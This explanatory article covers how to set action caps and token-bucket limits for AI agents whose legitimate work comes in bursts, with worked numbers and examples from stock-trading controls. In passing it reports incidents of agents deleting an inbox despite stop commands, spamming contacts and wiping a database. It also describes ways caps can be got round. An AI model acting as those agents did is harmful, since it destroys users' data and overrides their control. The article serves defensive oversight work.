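# Setting action caps for AI agents whose legitimate work comes in bursts

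## What an action cap does and how it fails

An action cap is a limit on how many actions an AI agent may take in a set time or in one task. Software outside the agent counts its actions as they happen and, when the count reaches the limit, refuses further actions, delays them or sends them to a person. A cap can cover record updates, messages, deletions or any other way the agent uses another program. Vendors offer much the same thing under the names rate limit, quota and budget.

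The hard part of using an action cap is choosing the number. Legitimate agent work comes in bursts, with days of little activity and then a very busy hour, so a cap low enough to stop a malfunctioning agent early will also stop some legitimate work.

### Agents and actions

An AI agent combines one or more generative AI models with "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools, according to *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST. The model writes a request to use a tool, known as a tool call. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. This cycle can go on for hours with nobody watching. NIST lists writing code, managing email and calendars, and shopping among agents' current uses.

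Tool calls are the usual unit for counting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 of them and studied each in isolation, because the researchers could not see how customers' requests fitted together into longer jobs. A model's turns would be a poorer unit. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models ration a shared budget, counts executable commands instead, since a single turn may contain none, one or several. Computation uses up the budget but saving a finished answer does not, so an agent that has run out can still hand in what it has.

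A cap meant to prevent harm works better with a narrower unit, counting only actions that change something outside the agent system. NIST similarly confines its inquiry to agents whose actions affect "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system. An agent that reads a customer record a thousand times may run up a bill, but it doesn't change the record. The software-hosting company GitHub has built an agent product around this distinction between reading and writing. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a design in which agents have read-only access and every write goes through a separate channel. Each type of write has its own cap. The defaults in GitHub's *Safe Outputs* include one new pull request (a proposed code change) but ten closures of existing ones.

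Even a count of writes can mislead, because one command can change thousands of records. Willison (2026) reproduced a chat from February 2026 in which an agent issued a command meant to trash every email in an inbox that was older than 15 February and not on a keep list. A cap that counts commands would count that as one action. A cap on deletions has to count the deleted messages or add up a quantity included in each request. *Temporal policies*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, describes rules that support both such sums and plain counts.

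### Why the counting happens outside the agent

The inbox belonged to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, and the agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Yue had told it to confirm before acting. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Yue had first tried the assistant on a small "toy" inbox, and that the full inbox was too large for the same safeguard. According to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the instruction was lost during context compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limited memory. Repeated commands to stop had no effect, and Yue had to run to the agent's host computer to shut it down.

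The account is Yue's own, but it describes nothing unusual. A limit written into a prompt is more text for the model to process, and it can disappear or be overridden by other text. A counter in a separate program keeps its count whatever happens to the conversation.

That program is often a gateway, a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a product that lets a security team write rules without changing the agent's code. The gateway checks each request before allowing or denying it. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* argues for setting limits at the gateway because every call passes through it, so the limits hold however the agent behaves. The gateway must also be able to distinguish between tools. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reported that the July 2026 version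 of MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools, requires a header that names the tool and that ordinary network software can read.

An action cap lets an agent work without human review until it reaches the limit. Having a person approve every action is hard on long jobs. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and suggests one reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

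An action cap also works when nobody knows what went wrong. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases, mostly from public bug reports, in which agents overspent on model usage. Retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing step, were the largest group (27 of the 110 entries in Khan's wider collection). Other causes included conversations that kept growing and work that fanned out to many sub-agents. A spending limit bounds the loss in each case, even if the agent never halts. Khan's cases concern money rather than wrong actions, and because they came from a search for failures, they can't show how common failures are. But the same arithmetic applies to actions. If no single action can do more than *h* of harm, a cap of *N* actions limits the harm to *N* × *h*, whether the cause was a loop, a misread goal or a bad line of data.

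Much then depends on *h*. A person can correct a wrong phone number in a customer record but can't recall an email that has sent one customer's medical history to another. Anthropic used Claude to classify the tool calls in its sample and estimates that only 0.8% were irreversible. For those, the first action may do all the harm, so permissions have to deal with them. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents under strict controls, separates permissions from budgets. Its budgets limit how much permitted work may run but don't authorize any of it. If an agent has no need to delete accounts, the system should refuse its first attempt rather than allow 40 before a cap stops it.

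### Caps and circuit breakers

Khan, like many engineers, uses "circuit breaker" for tools that halt an agent when its spending crosses a threshold. An older use of the term in software refers to a tool with a different purpose.

*Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) describes a wrapper that counts failed calls to a remote service and resets the count to zero after any success. In Fowler's example, the breaker opens after five failures in a row, and every later call returns an error immediately without trying to reach the service. A fuller version waits, makes one trial call and closes again if the call succeeds. This keeps the caller from waiting on a dead service and avoids adding load to a struggling one.

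An action cap counts every action an agent takes, including the successful ones. Suppose an agent writes wrong phone numbers into 100 customer records a minute. The database accepts every write, so a circuit breaker's failure count stays at zero while the cap's count rises by 100 a minute. If the database goes down, the breaker will open even if the agent is doing nothing wrong.

### Rates, totals and trips

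A cap can be a rate, which limits actions per unit of time, or a total, which limits actions per task. GitHub uses both. One of its sample rates lets a user start at most five runs of a workflow in 60 minutes. Its default total lets an agent assign work to only one other agent within a run. GitHub limits this because one workflow could start three agents, each of which starts three more; at that pace the tenth round alone would add 59,049 agents. With a total of one, the chain grows by one agent at a time. Totals can be much larger. In the experiments in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) on attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, the gateway allowed 400 tool calls and 100 model calls per task.

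A cap on the rate of actions renews as time passes, so an agent limited to 40 actions an hour can still take 960 a day. A cap on total actions per task does not renew during the task, but it doesn't limit how fast the agent acts, and the agent gets a new allowance with each task.

A trip occurs when an agent reaches its cap. A hard cap then refuses further actions, while a soft cap issues a warning, slows the agent or refers the decision to a person, and somebody can override it. After a trip, LangChain, a software library for building agents, can block the extra calls and let the agent carry on with other work (the default), raise an error, or end the run. GitHub also slows its agents before any trip with a ten-second wait between assignments, which users cannot switch off. It can hold sensitive actions for a reviewer too. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey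 of agents that help run computer networks, argues that budgets are useful beyond saving money because they set a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, escalate or undo its work.

After a trip, a reviewer may grant a cap increase, which raises the cap temporarily or permanently. Reviewers who handle many routine requests may pay less attention to each, a decline called approval fatigue.

The counting itself can go wrong. AWS's temporal policies count within a session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so the caller can reset the count by starting a new session. The limits in AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* "fail open", meaning that requests go through if the limiter is down, and AWS tells customers not to rely on these limits alone for security. In one of Khan's tests, sub-agents that drew on a shared budget without coordination exceeded it in all 30 trials, while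 a properly locked counter, which makes sub-agents take turns, kept them within it in all 30. *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for agents, avoids sharing by having an agent that hands over work also hand over part of its own allowance. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent agent could increase its own allowance by handing over a negative one. A count of one kind of activity can also miss another. AWS points out that a retry loop shows up as many requests, a heavy reasoning task as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), and a long research session as a connection held open with little traffic.

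Careful engineering can close most of these gaps. It leaves open what the number should be.

### The customer-records agent

Suppose an agent updates customer records for a company. Its baseline, the record of normal activity from which the company calculates a cap, shows about 20 updates an hour. At month end, it legitimately makes 2,000 updates in one hour. This is a burst, a short period of activity far above the average, legitimate or not. Later, a fault causes the agent to make 100 wrong updates a minute. It has become a runaway, an agent that keeps taking harmful or useless actions because of a fault, a loop or a misread goal.

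A cap of 40 an hour, twice normal use, stops the runaway after 24 seconds and 40 wrong records. It also stops the month-end run at its 40th update, with 1,960 still to do. When a cap stops legitimate work like this, it is a false trip. If the company raises the cap to 2,500 an hour, the month-end run finishes with 500 to spare, but the runaway can spoil 2,500 records over 25 minutes before the cap stops it. A runaway that the cap stops late or never is a missed runaway.

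Both figures for the fault assume that tripping the cap stops the agent until somebody looks at it. If the agent is allowed to resume when the next hour begins, and nobody looks for ten hours, the fault produces 400 wrong records under the tight cap and 25,000 under the loose one. A slower fault that made 30 wrong updates an hour would trip neither cap.

A shorter window can separate the month-end run from the fault only if the run's updates are spread out enough. Spread evenly over the hour, they come to about 33 a minute against the fault's 100, so a cap of 50 a minute would allow the run and stop the fault. But the company's software might release the whole batch in the first five minutes, at 400 a minute, which is four times the fault's rate.

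Some real runaways are easier to catch than this. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes Chris Boyd, a software engineer who used OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest. After Boyd gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. An agent that sends one digest a day has no month-end burst, so a cap of ten messages a day would have caught the runaway without blocking the digest. A cap is hard to choose only when an agent's legitimate work sometimes requires many actions in a short time.

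There are three main views on capping agents whose legitimate work comes in bursts. Advocates of tight caps set the number just above normal use, often at a high percentile of the baseline such as p90 or p99 (the values that 90% and 99% of observations do not exceed), and accept that the cap will sometimes stop legitimate work. Advocates of room for bursts add a burst allowance, the number of actions an agent may take at once above its steady rate. They usually do this with a token bucket, a rate limiter that adds permissions at a steady rate, stores them up to a maximum and uses one per action. Others would judge each action by what it does and give the count little weight. The three groups disagree about how closely ordinary bursts resemble runaways, whether stopping legitimate work does more harm than missing a runaway, whether caps gradually weaken when humans approve increases, and whether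 competition between companies leads to looser caps.

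## The case for tight caps set just above normal use

The argument for tight caps starts with how fast software can act. On 1 August 2012, a defect left the order-routing software of Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, unable to recognize when it had filled an order. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The US securities regulator, the SEC, found that Knight did not act on emails that had pointed to an error in the router before the market opened. At that pace, a cap of 100 market orders per customer order would have stopped the router after about 14 seconds without anyone having to act on the emails.

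AI agents are usually slower than that router but faster than the people watching them. If somebody takes ten minutes to notice the fault in the customer-records agent, there will be 1,000 wrong records to repair, compared with 40 under the tight cap. The limit on harm, *N* × *h*, applies whatever the cause and falls as *N* falls, so advocates of tight caps want the smallest *N* that still allows ordinary work.

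A tight cap helps when damage builds up over many actions, but speed alone doesn't justify one. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that an agent wiped the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, along with its backups. The agent did this with a single request to the company's cloud provider, so even a cap of one action would have allowed it.

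### Calculating the number

A company can look for the smallest workable cap by measuring normal work, after choosing what to count, for which type of task and over what period. A single cap on everything an agent does has to fit its busiest type of work, which makes the cap loose for the rest. Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection* describes a tool that recommends a separate limit for each operation on a website or other online service, because a login page and a password-reset page receive different traffic. The tool counts requests by session rather than network address, since many people can share an address. For the records agent, a sensible unit is updates per hour, with a separate count for the month-end run.

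The company then records the agent's activity for at least one full business cycle, which here is a month. A shorter record can miss the peak. Cloudflare calculates its recommendations from the previous seven days, a window that includes a month end only about a quarter of the time. That may suit a website whose visitors behave similarly every week, but the records agent's limit would depend on the date it was calculated.

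A new agent has no record of past use. Cloudflare suggests that customers with a low-confidence recommendation start in log mode, in which the software records each request over the limit but lets it through. Logging can't stop a runaway agent, so a new agent also needs a provisional cap. GitHub advises its users to start with conservative limits and increase them as needed. Operators can often estimate a cap from the agent's job. For example, an agent that looks after 3,000 customer records is unlikely to need 10,000 updates in a day.

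The provisional cap will distort the record, however, because no hour in it can be busier than the cap allowed. *Bounded Autonomy* handles a similar problem in setting token budgets by treating an interrupted run's token use as a minimum for what the task needed, or as unknown. A company could do the same with the action count for any hour in which the agent hit the provisional cap.

Next the company removes known incidents, since a fault left in the record raises the cap that should catch the next one. Unnoticed faults will stay in, but a percentile gives some protection against them. If a fault inflated three hours of a 720-hour month, it can move the p99 up by at most three places in the ranking, whereas a cap set at the busiest hour would equal the fault's peak. A percentile offers no protection against a fault that has run every day since the agent started, because the record has no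 fault-free days for comparison. *Bounded Autonomy* has a stricter test for the baseline, which includes a step only after trusted software has checked its result against the business's own data.

The company also needs a rule for what counts as an incident. It should exclude an hour only because the updates were wrong, not just because there were many of them. Otherwise it will exclude legitimate bursts and set a cap too low for its agent to do its work.

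After cleaning the record, the company sorts the hourly counts and finds a high percentile, such as the 99th (p99). In a 720-hour month, about seven hours lie above the p99. Suppose the p99 is 34 updates. A 15% margin for growth brings this to 39.1, which the company rounds up to a cap of 40.

The percentile a company chooses for a cap determines the rate of false trips. If the work stayed the same and the company added no margin, a p99 cap would trip in about seven hours of the next month, and a p90 cap in about 72. False trips become more frequent as an agent is given more caps. With ten p99 caps, it would trip at least one in almost 10% of hours if the ten counts varied independently.

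The month-end run will trip the cap every time. It takes up one hour in 720, or 0.14%, which puts it well beyond the p99. A longer record doesn't help, because 12 hours in a year of 8,760 is the same share. The company can instead give the run its own cap. Twelve runs a year are too few for a p99, so the company might take the largest (2,000 updates, say), add 25%, and allow 2,500 during the scheduled hour only. A fault in that hour could still spoil 2,500 records, but the cap stays at 40 for the rest of the month. The company can't do this for unscheduled peaks, such as a rush of corrections after a product recall. Those will trip the cap, and advocates of tight caps accept that in exchange for a low limit on harm.

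Finally, the company freezes the cap and sets a date to review it, since the cap will go out of date as the business changes. Limits that adjust themselves can avoid some false trips, but they can also rise along with a slowly growing fault.

### How little data a p99 rests on

The expected number of observations above a percentile is the sample size times the share above that percentile. For a p99 from 500 sessions, that is 500 × 0.01 = 5, and those five sessions largely determine where the cap goes.

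A p99 estimated from 500 sessions is sensitive to chance because only a few sessions determine it. If the sessions are independent, the number that exceed the true p99 (the value an endless record would give) follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 2.2. The true p99 therefore lies between the largest and tenth-largest recorded values with a probability of about 96%.

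For steady work that range may be narrow enough to ignore, but bursts make it very wide. Suppose the tenth-busiest session made 48 updates, the sixth-busiest 58 and the busiest 900. The usual method picks the sixth-busiest, giving a p99 of 58, but the true p99 could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 900. A 15% margin covers little of that range. The real uncertainty is even greater because sessions from the same month end tend to be busy together, so they provide less information than independent sessions would.

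A p90 from the same record has 50 observations above it, so it is much more stable, but a cap set there would trip ten times as often as one set at the p99. The company would need 5,000 sessions to get 50 observations above a p99. In the meantime, somebody can read the logs of the five busiest sessions to find out what the agent was doing, which will usually be more informative than a more precise p99.

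Cloudflare shows customers the p50, p90 and p99 but advises against using any one of them as the limit, because outliers may cause false positives. It instead recommends its own overall figure, which accounts for variation across all sessions and comes with a confidence rating. According to an earlier version of its documentation, Cloudflare made no recommendation unless at least 50 sessions had used an operation within a day. Fifty sessions is a small sample for estimating a p99, which at that size is the value for the busiest session.

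*Bounded Autonomy* used a more careful method but still had too little data. It gave each step of a task a token budget, starting from the 95th percentile of use in a set of training tasks. To estimate how far that percentile might fall short, it held back a fifth of the tasks at a time, recalculated the percentile from the rest and measured how far each held-back task went above or below it. It then ranked these differences, added one near the top to the original percentile and added a further 2%.

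They sorted the differences from *n* training tasks in ascending order and picked number ⌈(*n* + 1) × 0.95⌉ (the brackets mean "round up"). For 210 telecom tasks that is number 201, which leaves nine larger differences. For 23 airline tasks it is number 23, the largest, so a single task set the allowance for all the others. Even the largest of 23 independent observations has a 31% chance (0.95²³) of falling below the true 95th percentile.

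With fewer than 19 tasks, the difference the formula requires doesn't exist, and the smallest of the paper's five domains had only three tasks. The researchers claim no general statistical guarantee for the adjustment.

### Settings in use

GitHub set some very tight caps without a baseline. Besides the limit of one assignment to another agent, the defaults allow each run one assignment to a bot and one start of another workflow. GitHub chose a limit of one by reasoning about how chains of agents grow. That reasoning applies from an agent's first day, which answers the objection about new agents. But it works only because a limit of one stops a chain from branching, and no similar reasoning would produce a cap of 40 record updates an hour.

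GitHub's other defaults are closer to rules of thumb. The agent's part of a workflow can run for up to 20 minutes, compared with 360 for other jobs, and the software waits five seconds between workflow starts. Users who want to limit runs per person can allow one to ten in a window of up to three hours. People with permission to change the project's code are exempt by default, so a team has to remove the exemption if it wants the limit to cover its own developers.

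*Bounded Autonomy* limited every task in all five domains to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes. Without the paper's controls, an agent using the model Qwen averaged about 277,000 tokens on a telecom task and 6,100 on a task from the smallest domain. A cap that leaves room for the first can hardly sit just above normal use for the second. The 400-call limit is a backstop, and the token budgets are the tighter limits. The researchers chose each domain's total token cap using a separate set of validation tasks, only six of them for the airline domain, and froze it before the final test. Adjusting the cap after seeing the test results would have made it seem to interfere with normal work less than it did.

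The controls did little harm to ordinary work. Agents running on Qwen completed 76% of ordinary tasks with or without the controls. Agents running on DeepSeek, another model, completed 86% with the controls and 83% without. Results for single domains ranged from a loss of five percentage points to a gain of ten. The ten-point gain was in the airline domain, where it amounts to only two tasks out of 20.

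The controls also limited large excesses. When the researchers padded a tool's output with 512 kilobytes of repetitive text, the controls cut Qwen's token use by 77%. When they faked up to four timeouts to make the agent retry, the reduction was at most 5%, probably because a few extra attempts used too little to reach the budget. A small or slow fault can stay under a tight cap on a total, just as it can stay under a tight cap on a rate.

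Much of the result depended on what happened after a trip. The system kept 10% of each task's tokens in reserve and could use them to restart an interrupted step, up to three times per task. With the reserve, agents under the three kinds of attack completed between 55% and 64% of tasks, compared with between 21% and 31% without it. These experiments tested a package of controls on tokens, so they don't isolate the effect of an action cap, but they suggest that a company can set a tighter cap if a trip pauses the work instead of ending it.

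### A precedent from stock trading

In 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires US stockbrokers with direct access to an exchange to use something like action caps. Under the rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), brokers must reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. They must also reject orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, whether judged one at a time or "over a short period of time". Each broker must control these checks itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

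SEC staff wrote in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that errors in automated systems can "rapidly compound", which is the same reason advocates of tight caps give for agents. The staff said orders must be checked before they reach the exchange, and rejected letting a bad order through and then trying to cancel it.

The staff prescribed no number or percentile, but a broker must be ready to show why it picked a threshold, how the threshold limits its exposure and how it checks that the threshold is still right. The SEC expects the choice to reflect the customer's business and finances as well as its trading patterns. A company with a new agent can do the same, relying on what it knows about the work until it has a record of the agent's activity.

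Merrill Lynch, a large broker owned by Bank of America, set its order limits far too high. In July 2011, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, most orders from its institutional share-trading business faced a hard limit of between 5 million and 25 million shares each. Senior managers in the business units had selected many of the thresholds. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares on a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. A mistaken order could have equaled 63 days of trading and still passed.

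The SEC found that Merrill Lynch had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. After the investigation began, the firm cut limits of 25 million shares to 50,000. It paid a $12.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

The individual errors had little in common. In September 2012 a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market all at once instead of spreading it over the day as the customer had asked, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013 the firm used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99%. A month later a trader was selling 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum in the last minute of the day. According to ICE's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), the trader feared that part of the order had stuck in the firm's system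 and entered another for 150,000, and the price fell from $90.24 to $0.01.

A limit of 50,000 shares per order would have blocked every one of these orders without anyone having to predict a wrong algorithm or a worried trader. This is good evidence that a low cap works whatever the cause.

The same cases show that a cap's effect depends heavily on the unit it limits. The first Anadarko order was only about 12% of the stock's average daily volume, so a limit just above a normal day's trading would have let it through. The Tyco order was the right size but went out too fast. A cap on each order as it reaches the market would have stopped the mistake while still letting the firm buy the 200,000 shares in small pieces through the day, as the customer wanted. Some of an agent's bursts could also be spread out to fit under a tight cap, if the work can wait.

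Merrill Lynch reviewed its controls, but SEC Actions notes that the firm confirmed they were functioning as expected and never considered whether such high thresholds were effective. It had evidence that they might not be, having filed more than 200 petitions with the exchanges over erroneous trades. A company that reviews an agent's cap could make the same mistake by checking only that the counter works. A year without a trip may mean that the agent behaved well or that the cap was too high to matter. Testing the cap against replays of past faults and the busiest legitimate hours would help show which.

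In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, recommends a test of this kind, checking whether a firm's limits would stop mistaken orders in different scenarios. FINRA still finds firms that set unreasonable thresholds or can't document why theirs are reasonable. Its examples of good practice include limits that draw on a stock's average daily volume and the firm's own past orders.

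Both regulators allow firms to adjust their caps. FINRA's good practices include soft blocks that staff can release after recording their reasons, and temporary increases after which the limit returns to its original value. The SEC's staff let brokers change a threshold after it trips if the circumstances justify the change and the brokers document why. The precedent supports automatic limits that somebody can justify, but it doesn't show that those limits should be set just above the p99.

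Brokers also have an advantage over companies that run agents, because average daily volume comes from the whole market and one firm's faults usually have little effect on it. An agent's baseline is often based only on its own past activity, including any faults that nobody has found. Sometimes a company can find an outside measure. For the records agent, this could be the number of customers who reported a change of address or phone number that month.

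## The case for leaving room for bursts

A cap set just above an agent's normal use trips during its busiest hours, which may be when it is most useful. If the records agent can't do the month-end run, the company still needs people to do it. Advocates of burst allowances argue that useful automation is naturally uneven. They would let an agent work very fast for a short time but limit how much it can do over a longer period.

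Some of the unevenness comes from the work. *Rate limits*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, lists data migrations, analytical jobs and flash sales among the common reasons that customers' software hits the company's limits. Agents also spend much of their time waiting. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyzed a day of activity from three deployed applications, including 35,037 sessions of a coding agent. The median session was active for only 20% of its lifetime. Otherwise, sessions waited for things like a person's approval, another agent's result or a new instruction, usually for one to ten minutes at a time but sometimes overnight. An agent that is active for a fifth of a session works during that time at five times its average rate for the whole session.

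Some systems create bursts on purpose. *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) describes software that finds coding tasks that don't depend on each other and starts them all at once, each with its own agent. On simulated tasks with no limit on the number of agents, this finished the work up to 14.3 times as fast, so the agents' combined rate of actions would rise by about the same factor. With real model calls on a machine that could handle two at once, the work finished only 1.4 times as fast. Neither paper measured anything as extreme as the month-end run, at 100 times the usual hourly rate, but both suggest that an agent's average rate is a poor guide to its rate in busy minutes.

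The other half of the argument is that people switch off a cap that keeps stopping good work. *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a program that limited how fast a computer could contact new machines. Twycross and Williamson expected users to uninstall it if it interfered with their email. In *Rate Limiting AI Agents*, Wang describes teams that send an engineer an urgent alert for every refused request, then end up ignoring the alerts or setting limits so high that they constrain nothing. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for agents. Both accounts rest on engineers' judgment, and neither measures how often teams abandon a cap.

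### How a token bucket works

The usual way to leave room for bursts is a token bucket. Its tokens are permissions to act and have nothing to do with the chunks of text a model processes. The company chooses a steady rate *r* and a burst allowance *b*, and the software then follows four rules:

1. The bucket starts full, with *b* permissions.
2. The software adds *r* permissions an hour and discards any that would take the total above *b*.
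3. When the agent asks to act, the software removes one permission and lets the action through.
4. If the bucket is empty, the cap trips, and the software refuses or delays the action.

The software can apply the second rule without a timer. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) describes a version that stores the time of the last refill and, when the next request arrives, calculates how many permissions to add. The software can also require more permissions for some actions than for others. A company might require one permission for a change of address and ten for a refund.

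At the start of any period of length *t*, the bucket holds at most *b* permissions, and it gains at most *rt* more before the period ends, so the agent can take at most *b* + *rt* actions in that period. With *b* = 100 and *r* = 60 an hour, the limit is 101 actions in any minute and 1,540 in any day. The burst allowance makes up nearly all of the first limit and very little of the second. A total cap on a task is the special case where *r* is zero.

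*Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997) set the same limit on the data a sender may put through a network. Under the specification, network equipment should not treat traffic above the limit as unusual or a sign of error, because large amounts of it would be normal in some places. Advocates of burst allowances take a similar view of agents that exceed their caps.

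Token buckets are common in the services that agents use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI services, lists Anthropic's limits on customer requests as one example. Tarjan writes in *Scaling your API with rate limiters* that Stripe gives each user a bucket and, after studying its traffic, let users briefly exceed the cap during events such as flash sales. AWS uses buckets for rented servers. According to its *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, a customer can launch 1,000 servers at once and then two a second, or terminate 1,000 at once and then 20 a second. AWS counts servers here, so a single request for 1,000 empties the bucket.

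These limits exist to share computing capacity. Launching servers uses capacity and terminating them frees it, which may be why AWS refills the termination bucket ten times as fast as the launch bucket. A company worried about damage would probably want the termination bucket to refill more slowly than the launch bucket, since terminating a server by mistake may destroy data, while launching one by mistake costs money.

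### The records agent with a large bucket

Suppose the company gives its records agent a burst allowance of 2,000 and a steady rate of 60 an hour. Normal use is 20 an hour, so the bucket is full at month end. All 2,000 updates in the run go through, even if the company's software releases them within five minutes.

A fault that makes 100 wrong updates a minute will usually start with a full bucket too. The bucket gains one permission a minute and loses 100, so it empties after about 20 minutes and 2,020 wrong updates. After that, the fault can make only one wrong update a minute. If nobody checks for ten hours, the total reaches 2,600. The cap of 2,500 an hour, which also let the month-end run through, would have allowed 25,000.

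Once the fault is fixed, the bucket refills slowly. Normal work uses 20 of the 60 permissions added each hour, so an empty bucket takes 2,000 ÷ 40 = 50 hours to fill. The month-end run also drains the bucket. If staff had to repeat the run 15 hours later because of a mistake in the source file, the bucket would hold only about 600 permissions, and the second run would hit the cap.

This bucket allows far more damage than the tight cap of 40 an hour, which would hold a ten-hour fault to 400 wrong updates. With no cap, the same fault would make 60,000. If staff get tired of false trips and leave the tight cap off more than about 4% of the time, or roughly a day a month, it will allow more damage on average than a large bucket that stays on. This assumes a fault is equally likely at any time.

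### Limiting what a runaway can use

The main objection to burst allowances is that a runaway agent gets the same allowance as one doing legitimate work. A bucket large enough for one busy hour a month also puts about 2,000 records at risk in nearly every other hour. Advocates can reply that the company should set the bucket size, *b*, by the damage it can tolerate and schedule known peaks.

To set *b* this way, the company decides how many wrong actions it could correct and how long a person will take to respond to a trip. Say its staff can correct 300 records in a day and somebody always responds within two hours. Then *b* + 2*r* can't exceed 300, and a steady rate of 60 an hour leaves 180 for *b*. Overnight, when a response may take ten hours, the steady rate alone would allow 600 wrong updates, so no burst allowance is small enough. The company could lower *r* at night, or have the software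 halt the agent at the first trip until somebody has looked at it.

Raising the bucket size *b* by 100 adds 100 actions to the worst case, however long the fault lasts, while raising the refill rate *r* by 100 an hour adds 100 for every hour until somebody responds. A bigger bucket is therefore often the safer choice for an agent that runs unattended. AWS tells customers who need higher limits to ask for a faster refill before a bigger bucket, which makes sense for heavy, steady traffic.

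A burst allowance chosen to limit damage will usually be too small for the month-end run, so the company announces the run in advance, as it could also do under a tight cap. It keeps *b* at 100 for most of the month and raises it to 2,000 for the scheduled hour. On any other day, the same fault empties the bucket in just over a minute, after about 101 wrong updates. During the scheduled hour, it can still cause about 2,020.

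When a burst window opens, the software has to fill the bucket immediately, because normal refilling would take about two days, and it has to discard whatever is left above 100 when the window closes. A person or a scheduling program should open the window, since a faulty agent could otherwise open one for itself. The company can also base the allowance on the number of customers due for an update, since a run for 1,600 customers doesn't need 2,000 permissions.

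| Cap | Month-end run | Wrong updates before the first trip | Wrong updates if nobody looks for ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 an hour | Stops at the 40th update | 40 | 400 |
| 2,500 an hour | Passes | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| *b* = 2,000, *r* = 60 | Passes | About 2,020 | 2,600 |
| *b* = 100, *r* = 60, with a window | Passes in the window | About 101 | 700 |
| *b* = 100, *r* = 30, with a window | Passes in the window | About 101 | 400 |

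The last two figures in each row are for a fault outside the window. With a steady rate of 30, the small bucket allows no more damage over ten hours than the tight cap does, and the agent can still make 100 updates at once. The bucket does allow more damage than the cap over shorter periods.

Once both sides schedule the month-end run, they disagree mainly about unannounced peaks. A sudden batch of 90 corrections would fit within a bucket of 100 but exceed a cap of 40 an hour. A product recall that required 900 corrections would exceed both limits.

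### Setting the bucket by last month's bursts

Wang suggests a quicker way to choose the burst allowance. A company looks at the previous month's legitimate traffic, sets the bucket to roughly the p99 burst and then adjusts it in response to complaints about false trips.

A p99 rule can produce either a tight cap or a large bucket, depending on what the company counts as a burst. If the company ranks all 720 hours of the month, the p99 for the records agent is 34 updates, and the month-end run will trip the cap. If it ranks only the unusually busy periods, and there were 20 of them, the p99 is the largest one, which gives a bucket of 2,000.

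The company also can't tell from past traffic how much damage it can tolerate. An agent that issues refunds and one that corrects addresses might have identical p99 bursts, yet 500 wrong refunds would be much worse than 500 wrong addresses. Complaints also tend to push the cap up, because people notice when it stops their work but rarely notice that it is too loose until an agent gets out of control.

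Wang recognizes that an oversized bucket won't constrain a runaway agent, and recommends additional checks that halt an agent when it spends money at ten times the planned rate or keeps repeating the same call. The p99 burst is a useful measure of what the work needs, but the company should compare it with the largest runaway burst whose damage it could bear. If the p99 burst is smaller, it is a reasonable bucket size. If it is larger, the company can schedule the peaks, delay some of the work or accept some false trips, but enlarging the bucket to fit would allow more damage than the company has decided it can bear.

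### Limits over several periods

A token bucket is weakest against faults that run slightly faster than its steady rate. A fault that makes *f* updates an hour empties a full bucket in *b* ÷ (*f* − *r*) hours. With *b* = 100 and *r* = 60, a fault at 70 an hour makes 700 wrong updates over ten hours before it trips the cap, about seven times as many as the fault at 100 a minute. A fault at 60 an hour or less never trips it.

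A second limit over a longer period can catch these. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI limits requests both per minute and per day, and refuses a request as soon as a customer exceeds either limit. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives a more detailed model, which Google uses to decide when failures in an online service should wake an engineer.

Google's example starts with a service that promises to handle 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. The other 0.1% is its error budget. The "burn rate" is the speed at which failures use up that budget, and at a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts exactly 30 days. Google recommends three alerts as a starting point:

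- 2% of the budget gone in one hour (a burn rate of 14.4) sends an engineer an urgent page.
- 5% gone in six hours (a burn rate of 6) also sends a page.
- 10% gone in three days (a burn rate of 1) opens a ticket for somebody to deal with in working hours.
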